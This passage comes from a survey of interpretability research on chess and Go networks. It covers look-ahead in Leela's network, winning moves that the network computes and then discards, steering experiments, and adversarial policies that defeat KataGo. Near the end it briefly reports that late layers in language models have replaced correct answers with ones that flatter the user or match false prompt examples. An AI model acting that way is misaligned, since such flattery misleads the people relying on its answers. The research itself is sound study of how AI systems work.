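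Many such puzzles yield to simple pattern recognition. To remove them, Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker Leela network with only 390,000 parameters, and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10 percent.
- The strong network gave each of those moves at least 50 percent.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so the reply was fairly obvious and there was one definite third move to look for.

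About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 percent. The second condition limits the study to puzzles that the network solves. If the network fails a puzzle, it may represent any of many wrong lines, and a researcher wouldn't know which to look for. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting a few puzzles by hand, and report that they did not tune them to the results of their experiments.

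### Following a knight sacrifice through the network

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. The knight move is good only because of the rook move that follows, so a network that considered only the first move would have little reason to make it.

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find out where the network holds the information behind this choice. The method has four steps:

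1. Make a copy of the position with one small change that spoils the knight move. In this puzzle the change is on h6, which lies between h4 and the black king. A piece there blocks the rook's check, and White has given up a knight for a pawn's capture and nothing more.
2. Run the network on both positions and record its activity.
3. Run it on the original position again, but at one square in one layer, replace the activity with what the altered position produced there.
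4. Measure how much less probable the knight move becomes. A large drop means that the replaced activity carried information the network needed.

The most important square changes from layer to layer:

| Part of the network | Square with the largest effect | Its part in the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | h6 | The only square that differs between the two positions |
| Middle layers | h4 | Target of the third move, where the rook gives mate |
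| Late layers | g6 | Target of the first move, where the knight lands |

The first and last rows are unsurprising because the two runs differ only at h6 at the input, and the policy head computes the knight move's score partly from g6 at the output. But the design does not require the information to pass through h4, which is relevant only because of a move White has not yet made.

The same pattern appeared on average across all the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured effects in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares other than the altered one and the targets of the first and third moves. Those effects averaged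 0.55, enough to reduce the probability from 50 percent to 37 percent. The comparison is strict because they chose the square with the largest effect separately for each puzzle.

The result depends on how the researchers altered the positions. A drastic change would disturb activity all over the board and reveal little, so a program generated a few hundred small changes for each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept the changes that cut the strong network's probability for the right move to under 10 percent but hardly lowered the weak network's probability for that move. A shallow judgment of the board would therefore mostly miss the difference between the original and altered positions.

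### One weight out of 1.5 million

If the network uses information stored at h4 to decide on a knight move to g6, something must carry that information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn, and the twelfth head in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

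They then set only that weight to zero, a procedure known as ablation. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would take a move from 50 percent to 18 percent. As a control, they set the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once, and the effect was much smaller, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation. In most puzzles, the network could do without this one weight, either because other heads carry the same information or because the decision doesn't depend on it.

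Other heads seem to work out what the third move would accomplish. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. If a rook will land on h4, rook heads can show which squares it would then attack. To test this, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that moves there. They left the link to the piece's source square intact so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, and in 60 percent of them the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

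### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching and ablation show that activity on a square matters, but not what it encodes. To investigate that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from a network's activity. Their probe was given the target square of the first move and trained to predict the target square of the third.

The probe copies the way an attention head compares two squares. Let h(y) be the list of numbers on square y, and let t be the first move's target. The probe scores each square as

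score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c,

where U and V are tables of numbers that training adjusts, c is a constant, and the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The square with the highest score is the probe's answer. Jenner and colleagues trained it on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92 percent after layer 12.

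A probe can succeed by learning the task itself from the input that the network passes along. The researchers therefore trained the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. That probe reached 15 percent accuracy. Random guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2 percent of the time, so the board alone gives some clues, but most of the 92 percent accuracy must come from what the trained network learned.

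Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, and the control does not rule this out. In *38.3*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the probing result by itself would be very suggestive but hard to interpret, whereas the patching and ablation experiments show cause and effect but are less obviously about future moves. The two kinds of evidence also come from separate experiments. When Jenner's team subtracted the direction that the probe had found from the network's activity, the network often played worse, but random changes of similar size did as much harm. The team also tried adding something to the activity to make the network choose a particular different move, but did not succeed.

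### Five moves ahead, and perhaps seven

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to the same network to see how far ahead the effects extend. He sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, the first and second moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In a 123 puzzle, all three land on different squares.

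The target of the fifth move, the solver's third turn, had a noticeable effect in most kinds of five-move puzzle, though the effect varied in size. It was strong in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent captures the piece that made the third move and the solver then plays elsewhere. It was moderate in 11234 puzzles and barely visible in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The effect of the third move's target follows the same ranking in three-move puzzles. L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move's square to the first in some of these positions. Cruz concludes that the network applies one general mechanism at different distances into the future, although a few kinds of puzzle, such as 12334, don't fit.

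The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Cruz had to relax the filter to collect 2,200 seven-move puzzles. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. He thinks looking ahead to the seventh move is near the limit of what the network can do.

Cruz's probes could also decode the opponent's moves from the network with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those moves had no distinct effect. A probe can therefore find information that the network has not been shown to use. Jenner and colleagues had noticed the missing effect for the second move and offered two explanations. First, the reply in these puzzles is usually obvious, so the network may not need to compute it. Second, removing the opponent's best reply from consideration wouldn't make the solver's first move look any worse,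 so a test that measures how far that move's probability falls would not detect the removal.

### One line or several

The results so far come from puzzles with one good line. To test whether the network considers several, Cruz looked for positions with two lines, A and B, that the network rated about equally. The network had to give each first move a probability of at least 30 percent and each later move at least 70 percent. The two first moves and the two third moves had to land on four different squares, and the official solution could not end in checkmate. Out of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

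Patching the target of line B's third move often raised the odds that the network would choose line A's first move, and vice versa. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves.

The result suggests that the continuation of each line affects the score of its first move. It doesn't show that the network compares the lines before its final step. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. If both moves start at 50 percent and B's score falls by 1, A rises to 73 percent even though A's score hasn't changed. L12H12 also appears to handle the two lines separately, carrying information from B's third move to B's first and from A's third to A's first, with little exchange between the lines.

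Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly the word is defined. The network seems to follow two continuations, give each first move a score that reflects what comes after it, and rank the scores, which would be a very small search. But minimax also considers the opponent's possible replies and lowers a move's value when it finds a refutation. Cruz's puzzles can't show whether the network does this, because he selected positions in which the network was confident of the reply.

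Jenner described to Filan an unpublished test that comes closer to showing that the network compares moves. His team set up a few positions with two ways to start a checkmate and tracked the network's evaluation. The evaluation stayed high when they disrupted one of the two moves, but when they disrupted both, it fell by more than the sum of the separate effects. A program that takes the better of two results would behave this way.

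A simpler mechanism might produce the same effect. Suppose the network just adds up good signs, and each available mate adds 3 to the log odds of winning. The probability of winning is then 99.8 percent with two mates, 95 percent with one, and 50 percent with none. Losing the first mate lowers the probability by only about 5 points, while losing the second lowers it by 45, even though the network only computed a sum. Nobody can tell the two explanations apart without knowing which scale the team used, and Jenner said that they never found a way to test the effect rigorously across many puzzles.

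### Features for good and bad lines

Unlike the patching and probing experiments, sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to guess in advance what the network represents. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express the first network's activity as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers try to interpret each feature by looking at the positions that activate it most.

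In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) adapted the method to look for concepts involved in planning. He used older Leela networks with a different architecture from the one Jenner's team studied. From each starting position, he generated one line of moves that the network rated higher and others that it rated lower. The autoencoder received the network's activity for both the starting position and a position further along one of the lines. It was trained to use one set of features for what the good and bad lines had in common and another for what distinguished them. Of 2,048 features, about 73 were active at a time.

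The findings are modest. Poupart presents two hand-picked features, one that seems to concern the safety of pieces and one that seems to concern threats by a rook. If the dictionary had captured what makes a line good, a simple classifier should be able to use it to tell good lines from bad. Using the features meant to distinguish them, the classifier had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.57, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Some features just marked a particular square, and others were active for only one line.

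Even a much better dictionary would not settle whether the network looks ahead. Poupart ran the network on the later positions in a line, so a feature the autoencoder finds there shows how the network represents a rook threat that is already on the board. It does not show that the network represents the threat two moves before it exists.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, extended the method, using a newer and stronger Leela transformer. They replaced its attention heads and other layers with sparse approximations, which let them trace how features influence one another to produce a particular move. They also checked their interpretations against the rules of chess. A feature for the opponent's knights was correct every time. A feature for squares where the opposing queen threatens immediate checkmate was correct 67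 percent of the time and identified 10 percent of such squares.

Lin and colleagues traced several candidate moves in the same position and found that their paths through the network were largely separate and ran in parallel. This fits Cruz's finding that L12H12 handles two lines independently, and it fits a policy head that scores each move from its start and end squares. It makes it seem less likely that the network usually chooses a move by comparing results deep inside its layers.

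### Unusual positions and an unknown algorithm

Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. They used the 2.5 percent of puzzles that best suited their purpose, and many of these involve sacrifices. In 83 percent of them, compared with 47 percent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. In the remaining 17 percent, the effects were weaker and the L12H12 result was reversed: removing the single weight had less effect than removing the other 4,095. L12H12 may specialize in sacrifices. Cruz found that it matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in other lines.

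The averages also hide a lot of variation between puzzles. Jenner told Filan that some showed no effect, while in others a tiny intervention cut the probability of the right move from 50 or 60 percent to 10 percent or less. He guesses that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that in many positions simpler cues already determine the move. The restriction to solved puzzles matters less than it might, because Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found similar signs of look-ahead in puzzles that the network solves internally but plays wrongly.

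A harder objection is that the network may have learned very many patterns that span several moves. It could recognize "knight can give itself up on g6, rook can reach h4, king has no escape" as one arrangement of pieces, much as a player recognizes a fork. Activity on h4 would then matter because h4 is part of the pattern. Cruz acknowledges that his methods cannot separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

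The network reuses one mechanism for the third and fifth moves, and its piece-movement heads work for any square the piece might land on. Both findings count against the crudest version of this objection, in which each pattern is a separate piece of memory. The remaining dispute is partly about words. If a pattern includes a move that the player hasn't yet made, and the network can't choose correctly without that part, then the network is using a representation of a future move. That meets the definition of look-ahead, though perhaps not what most people mean by planning. The difference would show in unusual positions, where a general procedure should still work but memorized patterns should fail. Cruz suggests testing the network under slightly altered rules for this reason.

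### Looking ahead to what?

None of these experiments tested what aim the look-ahead serves. They found moves, squares and the routes by which information travels between them, which would be equally useful to a player with a different aim. For example, a network trained on a chess variant in which giving checkmate loses would also need to compute what a rook on h4 attacks.

The network's value head estimates its chances of winning. Jenner and colleagues repeated their patching and ablation experiments using this estimate instead of the move probabilities and got broadly the same results. The value and policy heads share the layers beneath them, but neither takes the other's output as input. Leela's policy head could therefore work just as well if someone deleted the value head, whereas Stockfish's evaluation determines its move.

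The shared layers might still represent something like winning, and this could influence the move. Lin and colleagues list a feature in a late layer that is active across the whole board when the network rates its position as very good, and another for very bad positions. These features could help select moves, or they could merely supply the value head. An experimenter could test this by reversing them during a game. If the network then planned competently toward defeat, setting up checkmates against its own king, it would have something like a goal that can be separated from the machinery that pursues it, as the mechanistic definition of goal-directedness requires. If it just played worse, it probably would not have such a goal. No result of this kind seems to have been published.

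The network's training also leaves its aim uncertain. The policy head learned to predict which moves a search would favor, and looking ahead is a good way to do that. In ordinary chess, a network that aimed to match the search would choose nearly the same moves as one that aimed to win, because the search was itself looking for wins. Evidence that the network represents a coming checkmate is consistent with either aim.

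Dolan and Dayan require a goal-directed animal to know what an action leads to and to want that outcome. Leela's network does fairly well on the first requirement. It gives up the knight when the rook can mate on h4 and keeps it when a piece on h6 would block the check, and the experiments show that this difference affects the decision through the rook's future square. The devaluation test for the second requirement can't be applied to the network, because its input leaves out the rule for who wins. If the rules changed so that giving mate lost the game, the network would still use its look-ahead to find the mate and sacrifice the knight for it.

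## Winning moves that Leela's network finds and does not play

The look-ahead experiments on Leela's network used puzzles that it solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong even though one or more of its middle layers ranked the right move first. They posted their paper in August 2025 as *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* and retitled it *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* in a 2026 revision. The new title states their conclusion, which complicates attempts to establish what a system will do by finding planning inside it.

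### Reading a choice before it is finished

Their main instrument is the logit lens, which researchers first used on language models in 2020. A logit is the raw score that a network gives an option before the last step turns scores into probabilities. The lens takes the activity at a middle layer and decodes it, in the words of *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), "as if it were the finished product". For Leela's network, the procedure is:

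1. Run the network normally up to some layer.
2. Set everything that the later layers would add to zero.
3. Keep the rescaling that the later layers apply, because the policy head expects numbers in that range.
4. Feed the result to the unchanged policy head, which gives a probability for every legal move.

The result is a policy for each layer, and Sandmann and colleagues entered all of them in a tournament. The policy read straight from the input was rated 351. Strength rose to 993 after layer 5, crept up to 1,117 after layer 11, then jumped to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the complete network. (The count starts at 0, so layer 13 is the second-to-last of the 15.)

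The lens assumes that the middle layers represent information in a format the policy head can decode, and in language models this assumption sometimes fails. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found two models in which, for more than half the layers, the top prediction was often just the input word. The paper's solution is to train a small translator for each layer so that its decoded prediction matches the final output. That would not help here, because the training penalizes the disagreements with the final output that Sandmann and colleagues were looking for. The steady rise in ratings suggests that the plain lens works reasonably well on Leela, but a bad move decoded from a middle layer may still be an error of the lens.

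### A mate in two, layer by layer

In the paper's leading example, Black can take a piece on f1 with the queen, giving check. White has to capture the queen, and Black then gives mate. Stockfish evaluates all 40 of Black's other legal moves as losing.

| Read after | Queen takes f1 | Most probable other move |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | Queen takes h2, 23.8% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | Queen takes h2, 31.0% |
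| Layer 11 | 60.3% | Queen takes h2, 23.3% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | Queen takes h2, 3.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | Knight to c7, 12.5% |
| Final output | 5.8% | Queen to c8, 37.0% |

The winning capture ranks first after each of the first 14 layers, but the last layer drops it to fourth. The network instead plays queen to c8, a retreat that leaves Black behind by the equivalent of nearly five pawns.

The early figures probably don't show that the network had found the mate. After layer 0, it also favored capturing on h2 and g3. Both captures give check but lose the queen, so a crude preference for captures with check would explain all three moves. The jump at layer 12, which contains the look-ahead head L12H12, is better evidence. Setting that head's weight between the squares of the third and first moves to zero cuts the winning move's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. Look-ahead was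 therefore still supporting the move at the end, but something else outweighed it.

The move this network ranks first commonly changes partway through its layers. In one puzzle that it solves, a knight sacrifice ranks first after layer 6, falls behind a queen check after layer 9 and a rook move after layer 12, and finishes first with a probability of 87.5 percent. Across 10,000 positions from games played by computers, the middle layers' ranking of moves bore little relation to the final ranking until about layer 12, whereas in language models the intermediate ranking approaches the final one almost steadily.

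### How many of these puzzles did the network really solve?

Sandmann and colleagues call such puzzles forgotten and collected them with nearly the same filters that Jenner and colleagues had used. The right first move had to rank first at some middle layer but not in the final output. The complete network also had to give more than 50 percent probability to each of the solver's later moves, so that it would finish the combination if someone else started it. This search produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and the matching search for solved puzzles produced 23,601.

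Those filters favor difficult combinations. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 88.6 percent. The published percentages imply that it found the winning move but did not play it in about 450 puzzles, or roughly two-fifths of those it failed. Four other Leela networks of different sizes and ages also fail some puzzles this way.

In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the solver's material balance falls below its starting level at some point in the winning line. The solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3 percent of these puzzles, while the network's choice is a quiet move in 68.3 percent.

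The tests for look-ahead gave much the same results in forgotten puzzles as in solved ones. In 85.9 percent of the forgotten puzzles tested, patching the square of the third move lowered the odds of the right move more than patching random squares usually did. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. In 61.6 percent of cases, removing the single attention weight in head L12H12 did more harm than removing the head's other 4,095 weights.

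Some of these puzzles count as "solved midway" only by luck. A puzzle qualifies if the right move leads after any one of the middle layers, and with that many chances a rule of thumb will sometimes pick the right move. After layer 13, the right move still led in only 3,781 of the 8,648. To find out how often it led because of look-ahead, the researchers took 2,068 of these in which patching had shown look-ahead to be present, and removed the single weight in L12H12. The right move lost its lead in 29.9 percent, compared with 9.8 percent when they removed all the head's other weights. Removing the corresponding weight in L13H3, a second look-ahead head that Cruz had identified, raised the figure to 44.4 percent. These are lower bounds, since the information may travel by other routes. They establish that the network computes and then discards many real solutions, though perhaps fewer than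 8,648.

### Steering against safe play

The replacement moves look cautious, so Sandmann and colleagues tested whether a learned preference for safety displaces the solutions. They had no direct way to find out how the network represents safety. Instead they used terms from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a 2016 version, which scores features such as the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. For a term c, a layer's preference is the average change that its moves would bring about:

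preference = Σ π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position now)],

where π(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m. If a layer gives 70 percent to a move that lowers king safety by 20 points and 30 percent to one that raises it by 10, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10 = −11. In the ordinary game positions, early and middle layers favored attacking moves, and from about layer 11 the preferences shifted toward protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

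To test whether the shift causes the forgetting or only accompanies it, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a network's activity to change its behavior. For each term, they calculated the direction of change in activity that most increases the final policy's preference for that term, averaged it over the 10,000 game positions, and added or subtracted multiples of the average at all 64 squares.

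The best setting, applied after layer 13, just before the solutions disappear, made the network give less priority to reducing the opponent's threats. It raised the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. After removing 53 duplicates, so that no forgotten puzzle had been used to choose the setting, the researchers applied it to the forgotten puzzles and recovered 71.7 percent of them. Random directions helped far less, even when their strength was tuned in the same way.

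Steering also worked when applied after layer 2, with the network solving 92.1 percent of the general puzzles. About three-quarters of the gain in the right move's log odds still arose in the final layer, so the early steering mostly weakened the later reversal rather than helping the network find better solutions from the start.

The recovery may also have a less interesting explanation. Puzzle solutions are mostly captures, checks and sacrifices, so any push toward such moves should raise the score, even if it has nothing to do with safety. In the general set, the same setting also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each Stockfish term distinguishes captures, checks and sacrifices from other moves, and found that the terms that do so better also tend to steer better. Three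 of the four safety terms worked clearly better than this would predict, and the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, only slightly better. The two explanations are hard to separate completely because the researchers count avoiding sacrifices as part of safe play.

The steering experiments cover a single network, and the Stockfish terms describe only the position one move ahead. Nobody has traced how the last layer produces the preference for caution. That layer does improve play overall. The complete network is rated 598 points above the policy read after layer 13, an expected score of about 97 percent. Caution evidently helps in most games, and puzzles are made up of positions where it doesn't.

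### The training target asked for the winning move

Leela's policy head learned to match the results of a search, so the error could come from its training targets. If the training search favored quiet moves in these positions, the network would have reproduced those targets correctly.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on every puzzle. In the forgotten puzzles, the search spent an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 percent of them. The policy head would have been trained to reproduce these visit shares. The policy read after layer 13 was closer to those shares than the final output was in 77.5 percent of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3 percent of solved ones.

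The positions almost certainly never came up in training. The network seems to have learned that caution is usually right and applied this to positions where it is wrong. This is a small case of failure under distribution shift, when a system faces situations that differ from those it was trained on.

The forgotten puzzles don't show whether the network aims to win or to match the search, because both aims call for the sacrifice and the network plays something else. Ordinary chess hardly distinguishes the two aims either. A third candidate, playing safely, does predict the network's choice. Kenton and colleagues proposed to tell a goal from a means by breaking the link between the two. These puzzles break the link between safety and winning, and the network still plays safely. By that standard, safety looks like an end in itself, but the test requires a system that can learn the link is broken,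 and a frozen network can't. "Habit", in Dolan and Dayan's sense, seems a better word for this behavior.

### What it costs the search to find them again

The complete engine plays nearly all the winning moves that the network alone finds but does not play. Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine with its normal settings, first with the ordinary policy and then with the policy read after layer 13, and counted how often it played the right first move. When it evaluates only one position, the engine plays the policy's top move.

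| Positions evaluated | Ordinary policy | Policy read after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With the ordinary policy, the engine needed 32 evaluations to do about as well as the version without the last layer did with 8. On puzzles that the network solves, the last layer helped at first, but the version without it reached 98.6 percent with 8 evaluations.

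A simplified search shows where the extra search comes from. In the mate-in-two example, suppose the winning capture is worth 1, and losing moves and untried moves are worth 0. Until the search tries the capture, the AlphaZero formula picks the move with the highest P/(1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search tries queen to c8 six times, queen to d7 four times and rook to d7 twice before it tries the capture. It then tries only the capture, which has seven of the first 19 tries, more than any other move. With the probabilities read after layer 13, the search would have tried the capture first.

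The recovery depends on the value head rating the position as winning once the search has played the move. In 49 forgotten puzzles, the training search did not choose the right move, and in most of these the value head had rated the position after that move as losing.

A system without search has nothing to correct the output of its last layer. Sandmann and colleagues cite earlier reports that late layers in language models replaced a correct answer from the middle layers with one that matched false examples in the prompt or flattered the user. They suspect that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, may be less able than Leela to recover from such errors. Training can reward a correct line of thought only if the model sometimes produces one, whereas Leela's search can override a poor first guess. This argument is based on how the systems work, and the chess experiments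 do not test it.

### Which part wants to win?

Mechanistic and behavioral testers examining the network on the same forgotten puzzle would correctly report different findings. The mechanistic tester would find representations of future moves that affect the decision, and might expect the network to play the winning move, while the behavioral tester would see it miss a mate in two.

MEG scores vary just as widely. With one winning move among 41, a player who always plays it scores ln 41, or 3.71. The policy read after layer 12 gives the move a probability of 88.3 percent and scores 2.92. The final policy gives it 5.8 percent and scores 0.02, hardly better than random play. But a program that used the value head to rate the position after each legal move, and played the highest-rated move, would score 3.71. The value head puts Black's chance of winning at 99.8 percent after the capture and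 at no more than 0.3 percent after any other move.

The value head favors the position after the right move in 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, which might suggest looking for the goal there, but its estimates reflect the win only after the move has been played. In the puzzle positions themselves, its average winning chance for the solver was 21.6 percent, compared with 63.0 percent in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues explain the low figure by showing that the value head roughly predicts how the network's own policy would fare. Averaging its estimates after every legal move, weighted by the policy's probability for each move, gives 23.0 percent, whereas minimax would use only the best move's value. The right move contributes more than half of that average, with a probability of 16.9 percent and a winning chance of 75.7 percent afterward.

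The value head's estimate of who will win is closer to a belief than to a goal. The value head doesn't select moves, and a player trying to lose could use the same estimates. Its output becomes a goal only when another part of the program selects moves that raise it. The policy head selects moves without using the value head's output, so no part of the bare network compares the two outputs to detect a conflict.

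The search does compare them, since it uses the value head's estimates to check the moves that the policy suggests. The complete engine therefore has both an estimate of its chances of winning and a process that acts on that estimate, as the mechanistic definition requires. The engine is also what an opponent plays against and has to predict. For both reasons, the goal of winning belongs most naturally to the engine.

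The bare network still has some goal, for the same reason that AlphaGo Zero's network had one without its search. The forgotten puzzles also show that its errors are systematic, since it tends to avoid sacrifices. An opponent who knows this can predict its moves in these positions better than one who assumes only that it aims to win and sometimes makes mistakes.

The same applies to the engine when it has little time. It misses 46 percent of the forgotten moves with eight evaluations and less than 1 percent with 2,048. It scores wins and chooses moves in the same way in both cases, so it would be odd to say that it acquires the goal somewhere in between. With more evaluations, the policy has less influence on which move the engine plays.

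## Go networks that read ladders and lose won games

Researchers found that Leela's chess network looks ahead five moves, or perhaps seven. In Go, a ladder is a forced sequence that can last for dozens of moves, yet beginners learn to read ladders in their first weeks.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every one of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

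A ladder begins when a stone has one liberty left. The defender extends onto it, which gives the group two liberties. The attacker fills one, and the defender has to extend again. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until they reach the edge, where the defender runs out of room and loses the whole chain. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path, the chain connects to it and escapes, leaving the attacker with a string of weak stones.

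According to the hobbyist xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, reading out a ladder can take about 60 moves. An engine can do this by searching, or its network may judge the ladder without a search. Ladders suit a test of look-ahead because they hardly branch, so a player must look many moves ahead but consider few alternatives, and because a tester can reverse the right answer by adding one distant stone. Their drawback as a test is that a player can skip the moves and just check whether a stone stands on the diagonal.

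### One channel for the ladder breaker

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du (2023) studied how the network of Leela Zero, a Go program that closely copies AlphaGo Zero, evaluates ladders. The network receives only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is. It has 40 layers with 256 channels each. A channel is a grid with one number for each point on the board. Information can travel at most two points in any direction per layer.

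Du made 50 pairs of positions with a ladder under way and the attacker to move. One position in each pair contained a breaker and the other didn't. On average, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7 percent without a breaker and 3.4 percent with one. Du then used activation patching, copying activity from the position with the breaker into the run without it, and measured

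effect = (L(patched) − L(no breaker)) / (L(breaker) − L(no breaker)),

where L is the log probability of the ladder move. An effect of 100 percent means that the copied activity accounts for the whole difference.

Copying only channel 118 in the first five layers, which changes just 1,805 numbers, had an effect of 79.9 percent, enough to lower the move's probability from 39.7 to about 5.6 percent. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7 percent. In one example position, information from the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the ladder move, so the network evaluates the ladder about as early as its design allows.

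When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the network's choice of moves changed completely, but channel 118 hardly changed. The channel therefore seems to detect a stone on the relevant diagonal, while other parts of the network recognize the ladder. Du identified 154 components that help produce the channel's signal, but they accounted for only 31.5 percent of the difference between the positions. The channel also covers only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run, although the other three seem to have similar channels.

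The network's choice depends on something that matters only many moves later, but that isn't good evidence that the network represents those moves. Four or five layers are probably too few to play out a long ladder step by step, and a rule about stones on diagonals would explain the results. The chess experiments gave stronger evidence of look-ahead because they located the effect on the square of a particular future move. Du patched whole channels, which can't show whether the points along the ladder's path matter.

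The same experiment on KataGo would show even less, because hand-written code works out ladders before the network runs. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) lists the network's inputs, which include the stones the opponent can capture in a ladder and the moves that would catch the opponent in one. A probe would find ladder results in the network's first layer because the program had put them there. The engine, which includes that code, does the planning, and the network only has to use the result.

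*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) takes another approach to the problem of distance. It describes freezing trained Go networks, adding an output for ladders and training only that output. This can succeed only if the frozen part already carries the information. On 166,500 test patterns, networks with transformer layers recognized ladders much better than purely convolutional ones, which pass information between neighboring points. The result again shows what information about ladders a network contains, but not how the network computes it.

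### Probes trained on human commentary

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) uses the vocabulary of Go players to study what Go networks represent. The researchers collected 9,524 full-board games with 458,182 comments by volunteer reviewers. They then trained probes to predict from a network's activity whether the comment on a position contained a given term, such as "atari", a threat to capture on the next move.

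The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the term above a random one whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. One of the two networks tested was trained to imitate the moves in 228,000 games, and the other was trained by self-play.

| Predicted from the network's activity | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|
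| "Pincer", an attack on a stone near a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Ko", a repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Average for terms in comments | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Average for patterns found by rules, including ladders | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The probes detected the rule-based patterns best in early layers and the reviewers' terms best in later ones. Scores were lower for comments partly because reviewers often don't mention what both players can see. Some ordinary words also scored well, such as "opponents" at 0.85 and 0.89, probably because they tend to occur alongside Go terms.

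Tomlin and colleagues don't claim that either network uses this information to choose moves. The two networks' scores across all the words had a correlation of 0.97, although one had learned to copy moves and the other to win. A tester looking for goals therefore couldn't tell from the concepts a network represents which of these it was trained to do.

### Losing to a beginner

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. It could not read KataGo's weights, but its search could run the network on any position to predict KataGo's replies.

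The first attacker beat KataGo's network without search in 99.9 percent of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A hard-coded rule against early passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a second attacker, using about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's own training had taken. It beat KataGo with or without the new rule. These are its results without the rule:

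| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human from about 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The researchers took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, returned to the last position KataGo could still have won in each, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move all five times.

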